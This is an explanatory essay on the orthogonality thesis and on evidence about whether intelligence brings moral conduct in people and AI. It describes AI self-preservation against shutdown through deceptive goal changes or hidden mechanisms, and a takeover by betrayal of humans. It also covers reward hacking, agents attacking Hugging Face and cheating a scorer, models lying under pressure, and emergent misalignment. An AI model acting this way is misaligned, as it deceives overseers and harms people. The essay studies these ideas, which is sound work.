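Yudkowsky argues for the thesis more directly. Suppose aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We could easily work out how to make a lot of them, and we would see that studying metallurgy and continuing to eat would help. The payment would give us a motive, but we would already have the ability to plan. Yudkowsky concludes that there could be an agent that uses the same ability simply because it wants paperclips.

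Yudkowsky draws a weak conclusion from this, that such an agent is possible, and a strong one, that it needn't be twisted or inefficient and could be at least as good at making paperclips as an equally able agent working for pay. The strong conclusion would be false if, for example, the agent could keep wanting paperclips only by being unable to reflect on how pointless they are. Yudkowsky thinks it would not need this blind spot, because it would judge any change to its goals by how many paperclips would result, and a future self that wanted something else would make fewer. He compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want anyone to die.

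The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the article, was much less confident in the strong conclusion than Yudkowsky. He suggested that AIs whose only goal is to spread their own influence might have an advantage, because other AIs would have to work to keep all their internal processes directed at the intended goal. A complicated goal might also take more resources to pursue than a simple one, since more of the system would need information about it.

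A small disadvantage of this kind might not matter much. In Christiano's toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and each project's productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of about two. If one project is also 5% less productive because of its goal, it still has about a 48% chance of winning. The disadvantage would matter more in a race long enough for luck to even out.

### Possible, easy and likely

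The orthogonality thesis is only that a superintelligence with terrible goals could exist. People often use it to support much stronger claims, such as that a superintelligence would be equally easy to build whatever its goal, or that the AI companies are likely to end up with one whose goals are terrible.

Bostrom writes that it would be easier to make an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, than one with human-like values. Yudkowsky's strong conclusion is that an agent that already wants paperclips would have no extra difficulty planning how to make them. This conclusion doesn't cover how hard it would be for a company to give an AI that goal or any other.

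*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that people who worry about AI often defend the claim about possibility and then talk as if they had established the claim about likelihood. The post describes two polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible in theory. The samples are tiny, and some people may have read "no relationship" as meaning only that neither logically implies the other. Still, the results suggest the name misleads people, since "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated" in statistics.

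One argument for the stronger claim is that the goals people could live with are a tiny part of all possible goals, so we shouldn't expect an AI to have one of them without a specific reason. This would be a good argument if companies picked AIs at random from all possible minds, but the odds of getting an acceptable goal depend on how the AI is picked. Nearly all possible strings of a hundred letters are gibberish, for example, yet people type sentences all day because they don't choose letters at random.

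The post lists several ways that process might favour goals that suit people. Almost all developers want an AI that people can live with. Perhaps an AI can't model human social life well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. Or perhaps the easiest way to build a general intelligence will be to copy a human brain, including its motives. The post doesn't claim that any of these is likely.

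However, developers have much less control over an AI's goals than a typist has over letters. They train a system until it behaves well in the situations they test, but the paperclip version of the metalworks program would have passed any test in which the best plan for making paperclips was also the best plan for the hospital. Finding out how often real training produces something like this requires experiments on AI systems, because the orthogonality thesis doesn't settle it. Armstrong likewise thinks his own argument is useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

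### An AI that changes its own goals

The thesis may also need a limit on the environments it covers, which Bostrom's wording leaves unclear. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish strong and weak versions differently from Yudkowsky. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In their strong version, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal in *every* environment, while in their weak version each combination is possible in *some* environment.

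Their counterexample to the strong version is an AI that wants only paperclips and becomes clever enough to realize that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they wouldn't believe it, because it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and makes its code clear enough for them to check.

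Even an agent that cares only about paperclips could expect to make more of them by changing its goals, as some invented numbers show. Suppose it would make 1,000 tonnes if people left it running, but expects a 90% chance that they will switch it off. On average, it would make 100 tonnes. With the new goals, it would make only 500 tonnes if left running, but the chance of a switch-off would fall to 10%, so the average would rise to 450 tonnes.

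In the story, the AI later becomes powerful enough to do whatever it likes with humanity, but it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips. A less intelligent AI might not have thought to change its goal, so here intelligence does affect an agent's final goals.

This works only if other agents can see that the change is real. Otherwise the AI would do better to pretend, or to hide a mechanism that would later restore its old goals. The AI must also need their goodwill. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change, so the full thesis would apply to it. An AI with only a small advantage over people might therefore have a reason to make itself trustworthy that a far more powerful one would lack.

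The paper also describes a world in which many equally advanced AIs compete so fiercely that falling slightly behind is fatal. Each can gain a little by caring less about its original goal and more about being a reliable ally or a frightening enemy. Eventually they might all have nearly the same goals, but they would have converged on whatever helps an AI survive, which could include blackmail and revenge as well as honesty.

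These examples don't affect the weak version, which is closer to Bostrom's claim about what is possible in principle. He had already noted that an agent might change its final goals so that others would trust it.

### Moral truth and good machines

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. A moral realist can accept the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom thinks an AI could be excellent at planning but lack the ability to fully understand moral facts, even if such facts exist and fully understanding them would make anyone act on them.

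Yudkowsky thinks a paperclip-making AI could predict very accurately what people would say about right and wrong, but not use that knowledge to choose its actions. In his view, the AI wouldn't be disagreeing with us about morality, and its ignoring morality wouldn't be evidence that morality is an illusion. Someone could reject this view by using a broader sense of intelligence, as Müller and Cannon do, or by holding that knowing what is right must motivate every possible mind.

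The thesis also does not imply that an AI will be bad. If great intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, it is compatible with sincere concern for people, and Yudkowsky relies on the thesis partly to argue that a good AI is possible. Christiano thinks that most of the plausible ways for the thesis to be false would be bad news, because if powerful AIs could not have certain goals, human values seem more likely to be ruled out than making paperclips.

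## The case that greater intelligence brings greater morality

Critics of the orthogonality thesis usually expect brilliant paperclip-makers to be rare rather than impossible. They think that whatever makes a mind clever should also make it better at seeing what is worth doing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, took this view in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as there are people with IQs of 180 who have mastered philosophy and science but now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks intelligence and goals usually diverge that far only when something forces them apart. He therefore proposes replacing the orthogonality thesis with a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

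### Learning and moral improvement

Aaronson's main evidence is the effect of education, which he argues has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He says it widened their sympathies, and he credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He allows for exceptions, such as A. Q. Khan, who learned how to build nuclear weapons. But he says anyone who thinks education generally makes people morally better has to admit that knowledge and goals are connected in practice.

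An AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and which is clever enough to deceive us, would have to understand human moral philosophy better than any human does, yet never use that understanding to question its goal. Aaronson acknowledges that this is possible but denies "that it's trivial."

He also treats the Second World War as a test on the scale of a civilization. In his view, most Nazi professors were second-rate, and Werner Heisenberg was one of the few exceptions. He argues that the Allies had most of the great physicists and codebreakers partly because the more moral side attracted more thoughtful people. This is weak evidence, because many of those physicists were Jewish refugees who would have had to flee Hitler whatever they thought of his ideas, and the winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union. The history of education is a better argument, since it covers far more people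 over a much longer period.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog builds on Aaronson's view in *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* (2023), arguing that an AI able to take over the world would have to reason well about almost everything, including mathematics. It would discover many mathematical truths even though nobody can see or touch them, so it could plausibly discover moral truths too. Bentham's Bulldog admits that we can imagine a superintelligence that wants only paperclips, but argues that this doesn't show a real one would be like that. We can also imagine a superintelligence that reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, as a few clever creationists do, yet we would expect a real one to work out that evolution is true.

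However, a mind could discover a moral truth without caring about it, as the philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). He grants that a smarter mind should, other things being equal, be better at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might answer moral questions and write ethics papers better than anyone else. But the orthogonality thesis is about goals, and a system that wanted only paperclips would have no motive to act on its moral conclusions.

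*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a chatbot whether a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The chatbot said no and gave sound moral reasons. That answer is a fair objection to stories in which a superintelligence disastrously misunderstands its instructions, but it is little evidence of what such a system would want. The author also points out that a system planning to disempower people would hardly tell us.

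Dung's distinction doesn't explain why education seems to have improved people's goals. A commenter under the essay by Bentham's Bulldog suggests that education has this effect because most people already care about others to some extent. A child who learns that stealing hurts the victim may stop stealing, but a psychopath who learns the same fact has no reason to stop. On this account, knowledge helps people act on moral goals they already have, and it would likewise help a paperclip-maker make paperclips.

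That accounts for much of Aaronson's evidence. Someone who turned against slavery after reading a former slave's memoir presumably already had some sympathy for other people. Even people who came to care about groups for whom they once felt nothing were extending a concern they already had for somebody. To show that learning can create such concern, Aaronson would need examples of minds that started with none.

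Even people who have sympathy don't always extend it to less intelligent creatures. *quick pig based intuition pump on superintelligence*, a post on the EA Forum, gives the example of a herd of pigs put on trial in Burgundy in 1379 for trampling a child. Three were executed and the rest were pardoned. Humanity has learned an enormous amount since then, yet it now gasses pigs on an industrial scale. Aaronson could point out that learning has also led many people to object to this, but they haven't stopped it. If a superintelligence were as far above us as we are above pigs, we would need its scruples about harming us to outweigh the convenience of doing so.

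Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning what matters morally and learning about the rest of the world may depend on each other. Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, developers couldn't easily leave out the moral part of a mind without damaging its other abilities. This is a reason to expect a superintelligence to be moral by default, though Railton doesn't claim that every one would be.

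Dung thinks Railton also confuses moral ability with moral goals. That objection may be hasty, because Railton writes of being "appropriately responsive" to what matters ethically, which could include being moved by it. If so, the question is whether a system needs moral goals to learn other things well. Dung agrees that a critic of the thesis would have to show that it does.

Dung finds some evidence that great ability does not limit an AI's goals. It comes from *reinforcement learning*, a training method in which developers choose a reward and the system learns whatever behaviour earns the most of it. Developers can use almost any reward, provided the system earns it often enough to learn from. Some game-playing systems have become very good at moving in circles forever to collect points, because this earned more reward than playing the game as intended. But Dung leaves open whether almost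 any reward could also produce the skills needed for a wide range of complex tasks in the real world. If only a few kinds of reward could do that, great ability would limit an AI's goals.

He also has to explain why an AI would keep its final goal when people sometimes change theirs. He suggests that the AI's goal may be like hunger or the need to breathe, which people don't reason themselves out of. This isn't very convincing, since people also value a religion or a country for its own sake and sometimes stop after thinking about it. His stronger answer is that in many AI systems, training may fix the goals by a process separate from the system's reasoning, and human goals may not form that way.

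### The argument from moral truth

Some moral realists think that nobody can really know what is right without caring about it. They rely on *moral internalism*, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Their argument goes like this:

1. There are moral truths, as moral realists believe.
2. A superintelligence would know these moral truths.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it.
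4. So a superintelligence would have some motivation to do what is right.

To conclude that the AI would actually do what is right, we must also assume that its moral motivation would be stronger than any other. Häggström calls this full set of assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true. He remarks on how benign the universe would be if any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter were bound to strive for the good.

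Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. But Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the share is probably smaller. The argument depends on a combination of views that most specialists don't hold, though a survey can't settle whether those views are true.

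If there are moral truths, whether a superintelligence would know them depends on how anyone comes to know them. A scientist can test a theory by experiment, but moral reasoning usually starts from intuitions and tries to make them consistent. A mind with very strange intuitions might reach a perfectly consistent but false morality. Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, because people have reasoned past some of the instincts that evolution gave them, such as disgust at harmless behaviour.

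An AI without conscious experience might also be unable to see why pain is bad, if pain is bad because of how it feels. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a sufficiently clever mind might work this out anyway, or might try to become conscious, much as we might seek out an experience if aliens told us it was the best thing in the universe.

The link between judgement and motivation is harder to defend, because philosophers mean several things by internalism. Many think moral motivation can be outweighed. An AI that would give up a thousand paperclips to save a life has some moral motivation, but it might still kill someone for two thousand. This version supports the fourth line of the argument but gives us very little protection.

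Others think that moral judgements motivate only psychologically normal people, or only practically rational agents. A superintelligence might well not be psychologically normal. It would be rational in the sense of choosing effective means to its ends, but an agent can do that without caring about morality. If "rational" also means caring about what is right, anyone who says that a superintelligence must be rational has assumed the conclusion.

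*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online post, tries to avoid these problems by claiming only that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. It argues that intelligence tends to produce true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that believing something is wrong tends to stop people from doing it. A commenter objects that these are only tendencies, and that if there were three such steps, each with an independent 80% chance of holding, all three would hold only about half the time. The commenter adds that the tendencies might become reliable only at extreme levels of intelligence, far above what an AI would need to disempower humanity.

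Dung grants the realist the strongest version of internalism, on which a sincere moral judgement always motivates, and argues that even this isn't enough. Philosophers have long discussed *amoralists*, people who understand moral theory very well but don't care about it, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice but never feels any pull to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist. They say the professor isn't making a genuine moral judgement when she calls an act wrong. She may mean only that other people call it "wrong", or she may not fully grasp the concept.

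We could describe an AI in the same way. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement. Dung observes that this is "not comforting", since it doesn't imply that the AI would have spared us.

A realist might answer that an AI unable to make moral judgements lacks some knowledge that a superintelligence would have. But the AI might know every fact the professor knows and still lack the motivation that would turn its opinions into sincere judgements. Dung argues that this lack has nothing to do with intelligence. Such a machine would be just as good at defeating us even if we refused to call it a superintelligence. A realist could reply that grasping moral concepts properly is an intellectual achievement, and that it changes whoever manages it. A paperclip-maker that foresaw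 this change would then have a reason to avoid fully grasping those concepts.

Even if greater intelligence did bring greater morality, that might not protect people. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow the true morality whether or not its designers liked the result. Häggström recalls a possibility that Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence*. If morality simply requires as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral AI would have a strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which is almost certainly not human brains.

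### Müller and Cannon's charge, and Häggström's answer

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for danger has a flaw that doesn't depend on whether moral realism is true. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Together, these seem to imply that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

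Müller and Cannon accept the first premise only for reflective intelligence and the second only for instrumental intelligence. On their reading, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, so its conclusion doesn't follow.

They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An AI that threatened humanity would need to be more like the general. A program that thinks only about Go moves can't kill anyone, however well it plays. To be dangerous, it has to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent.

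Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that the program's realizations would stop there. It supposedly can't realize that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that stabbing people hurts them and is therefore best avoided. People can think about their goals, change them and act on the new ones, so a mind that greatly exceeds ours should be able to too.

Häggström answers by considering four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a terrible goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, but then it would lack an ability that people have and wouldn't be a superintelligence. It might adopt a better goal and not act on it, but he thinks this makes no sense, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. It might be able to reflect but never do so. He thinks a superintelligence probably would reflect sometimes, though how often might depend on its design.

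Häggström expects that in most cases the AI would reflect on its goal and decide to keep it. Like Yudkowsky, he argues that a paperclip-maker would judge any new goal by how many paperclips it would lead to. If it considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would fully understand that goal and still reject it. It would change its goal only in unusual situations, for example if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy its paperclips unless it switched.

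He deals with the Go program's missing thoughts in a similar way. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but it might not conclude that it would be, because a more intelligent mind is also better at rejecting false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim that killing everyone is bad is false when the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the program could agree that killing everyone is bad and still not care.

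Häggström suggests that people's willingness to change their goals may be a sign of confusion about what they ultimately want. They try things until something suits them, and other people easily influence them in the meantime. The closest human comparison he offers to the paperclip-maker is a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to buy heroin.

This seems to answer the objection that the argument uses two kinds of intelligence. The paperclip-maker thinks about bribes, off switches and its own goals only in order to make paperclips. An AI could be as flexible as the general and still want to win the war.

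However, the answer assumes that the AI has one fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence couldn't see that protecting ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips. Häggström replied that an AI that switched for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal, and that its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits that this is somewhat circular, because the two sides disagree partly about whether a mind can have a permanently fixed goal. He therefore thinks the chance that moral truth would change an AI's goals lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

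An AI might not have a single fixed goal. Aaronson notes that ChatGPT's goal could be described as helping people or as predicting the next word, and he thinks later systems may have several goals that can change. Such an AI would have more reason to reflect, because its goals could conflict and it would have to decide which mattered more. It would still decide by standards it already had. If those included concern for people, reflection might strengthen that concern or lead the AI to discard it as inconsistent with its other standards.

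Müller and Cannon accept that defenders of the danger argument could repair it by adding that an AI may have moral insight without moral motivation. They say this claim would need its own defence, which Dung later tried to provide. They also accept that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe. So even if they are right, their criticism gives little reason to think such a machine would be safe.

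### Values that develop along with intelligence

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no intelligence can work without values. Living things have to keep finding food and avoiding harm, or they die. Natural selection has therefore given them internal signals that guide their behavior before a mistake kills them. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. More complex animals have many of these signals, and people also have feelings and social norms. These all influence what an organism notices as well as what it wants.

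Without them, Heylighen thinks, a mind would run into the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to consider, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities. An AI that tried to judge every possible action by the number of paperclips it would produce would never act.

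Language models avoid this problem because they learn from human writing, which teaches them what continuations are plausible. Heylighen argues that they absorb human values in the process. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost never answer "OK". Asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, it won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because hardly anything it has read would make that a plausible continuation. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these systems.

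But chess programs face the same explosion of possibilities and handle it very well. Stockfish ignores most lines of play and concentrates on those that seem likely to win. Heylighen counts any systematic preference as a value, so Stockfish has values in his sense, but they have nothing to do with morality. He answers that such shortcuts usually work for only one kind of problem, and that a mind able to act in the open world needs a much richer set of values. This is a reasonable objection to the idea of a machine that has one simple goal and nothing else to guide it.

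A rich set of values can still serve a terrible goal. An officer planning a massacre needs a good sense of what matters for transport, secrecy and his men's morale, but none of this has to make him question the massacre. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* argues that pursuing any goal requires ranking some things above others, but concedes that the ranking may apply only to the steps toward the final goal and not change the goal itself.

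Evolution also doesn't favour kindness to other species. Heylighen himself writes that natural selection promotes selfishness and that an organism sees others first of all as rivals. Wolves prey on sheep even though their intelligence and values developed together.

The reassuring part of Heylighen's argument depends on how companies currently build AI. If language models are kind, it is because they learned from people and people then rewarded them for being helpful. An AI trained differently might not be. Even for language models, Heylighen seems too confident. He says their training texts are highly unlikely to include plans for murder or theft, but novels, histories and court records contain many, usually presented with disapproval. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had also learned from human writing, and nobody had asked them to attack anyone. Heylighen warns that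 the harder developers push a system to maximize one measure, the more it will look for loopholes, which fits those agents' attempts to get their cheating past the automatic scorer.

A commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* suggests that morality is what being a social species feels like from the inside. On this view, lions or naked mole rats would have a different morality from ours if they were intelligent enough to have one. If this is right, an AI that lived among other AIs might develop a morality too, and our safety would depend on whether it counted us as part of its group.

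Heylighen thinks the danger would be greatest if AI agents had to survive by making copies of themselves. Those that copied themselves most successfully would spread, whether or not they were useful to people. They might compete with us for electricity, and he compares them to a computer virus that is intelligent and can adapt. Their intelligence and values would develop together, as his theory predicts, but those values could be hostile to ours.

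## Whether ability and good conduct rise together in people and in AI systems

Whether intelligence improves morals is partly a question of fact, and psychologists, economists and AI researchers have gathered evidence on it. Their studies use the word "moral" for different things. *Moral knowledge* is the ability to tell right from wrong and explain the difference. *Moral conduct* is what an agent does, especially when it could gain by doing wrong. The *ability to do harm* is how much damage an agent could cause if it were willing. A pharmacist may know why it is wrong to poison people and never consider doing it, yet still be better able to do it than most people.

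Hardly anyone in this debate denies that intelligence helps with moral knowledge, and it clearly increases the ability to do harm. The disagreement is mostly about whether it improves conduct, which is the hardest of the three to measure because people who behave badly tend to hide it.

### Intelligence and exploitative personalities

Psychologists call three personality traits that involve using other people the "dark triad". Machiavellianism is a cynical readiness to manipulate, narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, and psychopathy combines callousness with impulsive and often antisocial behaviour. According to the "evil genius" hypothesis, clever people have more of these traits because they can get away with exploiting others. Under the opposing "compensatory" hypothesis, people exploit others when they aren't clever enough to succeed by more respectable means.

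*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested both hypotheses by combining 48 samples with 10,313 people in total, nearly all from the United States or Canada. The average correlations between intelligence and the three traits lay between −0.05 and 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1 where values close to 0 mean that two traits have little or no tendency to rise or fall together. These results support neither hypothesis.

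That analysis left out prisoners and psychiatric patients. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), a later and larger analysis, covered 143 studies, many of them of offenders. The correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −0.075, so more intelligent people were, on average, very slightly less psychopathic. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone of above-average intelligence has about a 52% chance of being below average in psychopathy. The correlations of intelligence with Machiavellianism and narcissism were about 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

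Aaronson suggests that intelligence and goals stand at a "pretty large angle" that is not quite a right angle. A correlation is mathematically the cosine of an angle, so these figures can be expressed in the same terms. On Michels's figure, the angle between intelligence and *freedom from* psychopathy is about 86 degrees. This small correlation comes from the impulsive, thrill-seeking and criminal side of psychopathy, which goes with lower intelligence. Superficial charm, manipulation and grandiosity seem unrelated to intelligence. Clever people may therefore commit fewer rash offences but be just as willing to use others.

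Some data show a stronger link. When Michels pooled the original scores of 966 people from seven studies, the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −0.32, an angle of about 71 degrees. Most of the seven data sets gave correlations near −0.1 on their own, so differences between the groups may explain part of the pooled figure, and Michels puts more trust in the main analysis. Clearer Thinking, an organization that publishes psychological research and tools online, found in 701 people that higher IQ went with less narcissism (−0.20) and less sadism (−0.24), but not with less Machiavellianism (−0.02). None of these results suggests that clever people are worse than others, and a few suggest that they are modestly better.

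Most tests of Machiavellianism and narcissism ask people to describe themselves. A clever manipulator might recognize what a question is meant to measure and give the respectable answer, which would make intelligent people look better than they are. The tests also measure willingness to exploit people, not the damage done. Even if psychopathy is about as common among brilliant people as among everyone else, each brilliant psychopath can presumably do more harm.

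### People who study morality for a living

Professional ethicists are a good test of whether moral knowledge improves conduct, because they spend their careers reasoning about right and wrong. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 of them, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields (*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, 2014). They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails. For some of these, the researchers could also compare what the professors said with direct evidence of what they did.

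The ethicists had stricter opinions on some issues but didn't behave clearly better on any of them. The gap between opinion and conduct was widest on eating meat. About 60% of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, about the same as the other philosophers (33%) and not far below the other professors (45%).

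This supports Dung's claim that a mind can get better at moral reasoning without acting on the results. It doesn't refute Aaronson, whose argument was about education in general, because everyone in the survey was highly educated. Philosophers, including ethicists, did eat somewhat less meat than other professors. Ethicists don't obviously need to be more intelligent than their colleagues, so the survey tests the effect of thinking about morality rather than intelligence.

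### Cooperation that pays

Economists have tested conduct more directly by paying people according to how they treat each other. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) reports experiments with 792 students in Britain. In the main version, the students took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play a game in separate groups of higher and lower scorers. Nobody told them how the researchers had formed the groups.

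The game was a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and a player earns these points, which the researchers later turned into money:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

In any single round, defecting earned more whatever the partner did. But after each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again, so a game lasted four rounds on average, and a player who defected might lose the partner's cooperation in later rounds. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then never cooperates again. If you always cooperate, you can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points. If you defect from the start, you can expect 125 points, with 50 from the first round and 25 from each of about three more.

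Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. As they played more games with new partners, the higher scorers came to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time, while the lower scorers stayed at about 40%. Much of the difference arose because the lower scorers were more likely to defect just after a round in which both players had cooperated. Defecting gained them two points at once but lost them more later. In games that offered no such temptation, the two groups did about equally well.

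The higher scorers don't seem to have cooperated because they were kinder. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups were about equally likely to say they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. The higher scorers also punished defectors at least as often as the lower scorers. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of higher scorers.

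Cooperation could still be worthwhile in that shorter game, but it was riskier. If the only possible partners are the unforgiving cooperator described above and someone who always defects, cooperating in the longer game is the better choice when you think the cooperator is at least 16% likely. In the shorter game, that threshold rises to 38%. Higher intelligence seems to have helped people recognize when cooperation was worthwhile and keep cooperating.

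This kind of self-interest still did other people some good. In sessions that mixed higher and lower scorers, cooperation rose over time and the two groups' earnings tended to converge, so the higher scorers weren't simply gaining at the others' expense. An AI that needed people might also treat them well out of self-interest.

An agent that can do without its partner has less reason to cooperate. In the longer game, betraying the unforgiving cooperator scores higher than cooperating if the traitor can earn more than about 47 points a round alone. It also scores higher if the first betrayal earns more than 117 points, even if the traitor earns only 25 a round from then on. An AI that relied on people to run its power stations would be in much the same position as the students. One with enough robots could earn nearly as much without us, and seizing control of the world might be a single betrayal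 with an enormous gain and nobody left to punish it. Such an AI would stop cooperating if self-interest were its only reason to do so.

People often help others when they can expect nothing in return, so self-interest can't fully explain human decency. These experiments weren't designed to find the other reasons, but they show that when cooperation rises with intelligence, the cause need not be greater concern for others.

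### When the cleverer player knows it

The students in those experiments usually didn't know how clever their partners were, but an AI would probably know that it was cleverer than us. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) examines what difference this knowledge makes. In the study, 430 students in Germany played repeated games, and some of them saw their own test score and their partner's approximate score.

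In the prisoner's dilemma, which 100 of the students played, this information made the higher scorer in a pair less willing to trust the other. The odds that the higher scorer would open by cooperating fell by almost 80%, a drop of about 12.5 percentage points in probability. The effect grew with the gap between the scores. The drop in cooperation reduced lower scorers' earnings in the opening rounds by about 2.3 points, while higher scorers' earnings hardly changed. The higher scorers seem to have been protecting themselves against partners they thought might play badly.

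Another game gave higher scorers more opportunity to be pushy. Each player preferred a different one of two outcomes, but neither earned anything unless they both chose the same one, so the fair solution was to take turns. When players got 48 points for their preferred outcome and 25 for the other, higher scorers who knew that they were ahead had about 32% higher odds of insisting on their own preference. When the less favoured player would get only 12 points, they gave way instead. Lambrecht and colleagues conjecture that these higher scorers expected more resistance from partners with so much to lose.

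The cleverer players became less accommodating once they knew they were cleverer, except when they had reason to expect conflict. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that an AI would be generous toward people less capable than itself. But the players differed in ability only as much as university students do, and they were playing for a few euros.

### Knowledge and honesty in AI systems

In AI systems, moral knowledge seems to rise with ability. The psychologists Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), point to growing evidence that among models now in use, the more capable ones agree better with people's moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to companies' safety training, not to intelligence itself.

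Honesty is a useful test of conduct because it is easy to confuse with knowledge. A model that gives more correct answers may know more rather than be more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to separate the two. They first asked a model a question neutrally, several times and in different ways, to find out what it believed. Then they gave it a reason to say something else, such as by asking it to write on behalf of a company with an embarrassing secret. They counted an answer as a lie only if it contradicted what the model had said in response to the neutral questions.

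Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Many of the leading models of early 2025 lied often under pressure, including some that did well on older tests of "truthfulness", which partly measured knowledge. Fairly simple changes to a model's instructions or internal activity could make it more honest.

The model told some of these lies because it was playing a role that someone had given it. A press officer who lies for an employer may likewise be dishonest without having any plan of their own. The results are therefore weaker evidence of hostile goals than the word "lie" suggests, but they are good evidence that a model can become more knowledgeable without becoming more inclined to tell the truth.

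### One ability, different conduct

The most direct evidence that ability doesn't determine an AI's conduct comes from changing the conduct of a single model. Betley, Tan and colleagues did this by accident in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the code's author didn't mention to the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or about harming people in other ways.

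The resulting model behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or acted deceptively. On questions the researchers had selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect was weaker in the older GPT-3.5.

Another experiment suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. When the user in the training examples gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security, the code was just as unsafe, but the model didn't start behaving badly in general. One explanation is that the model had learned what sort of character would secretly give people dangerous code, and then behaved like that character in other situations.

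Later work showed how little it takes to make a model behave badly or well. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with other harmful material, including bad medical advice, and in a model with half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to make a misaligned model behave well again.

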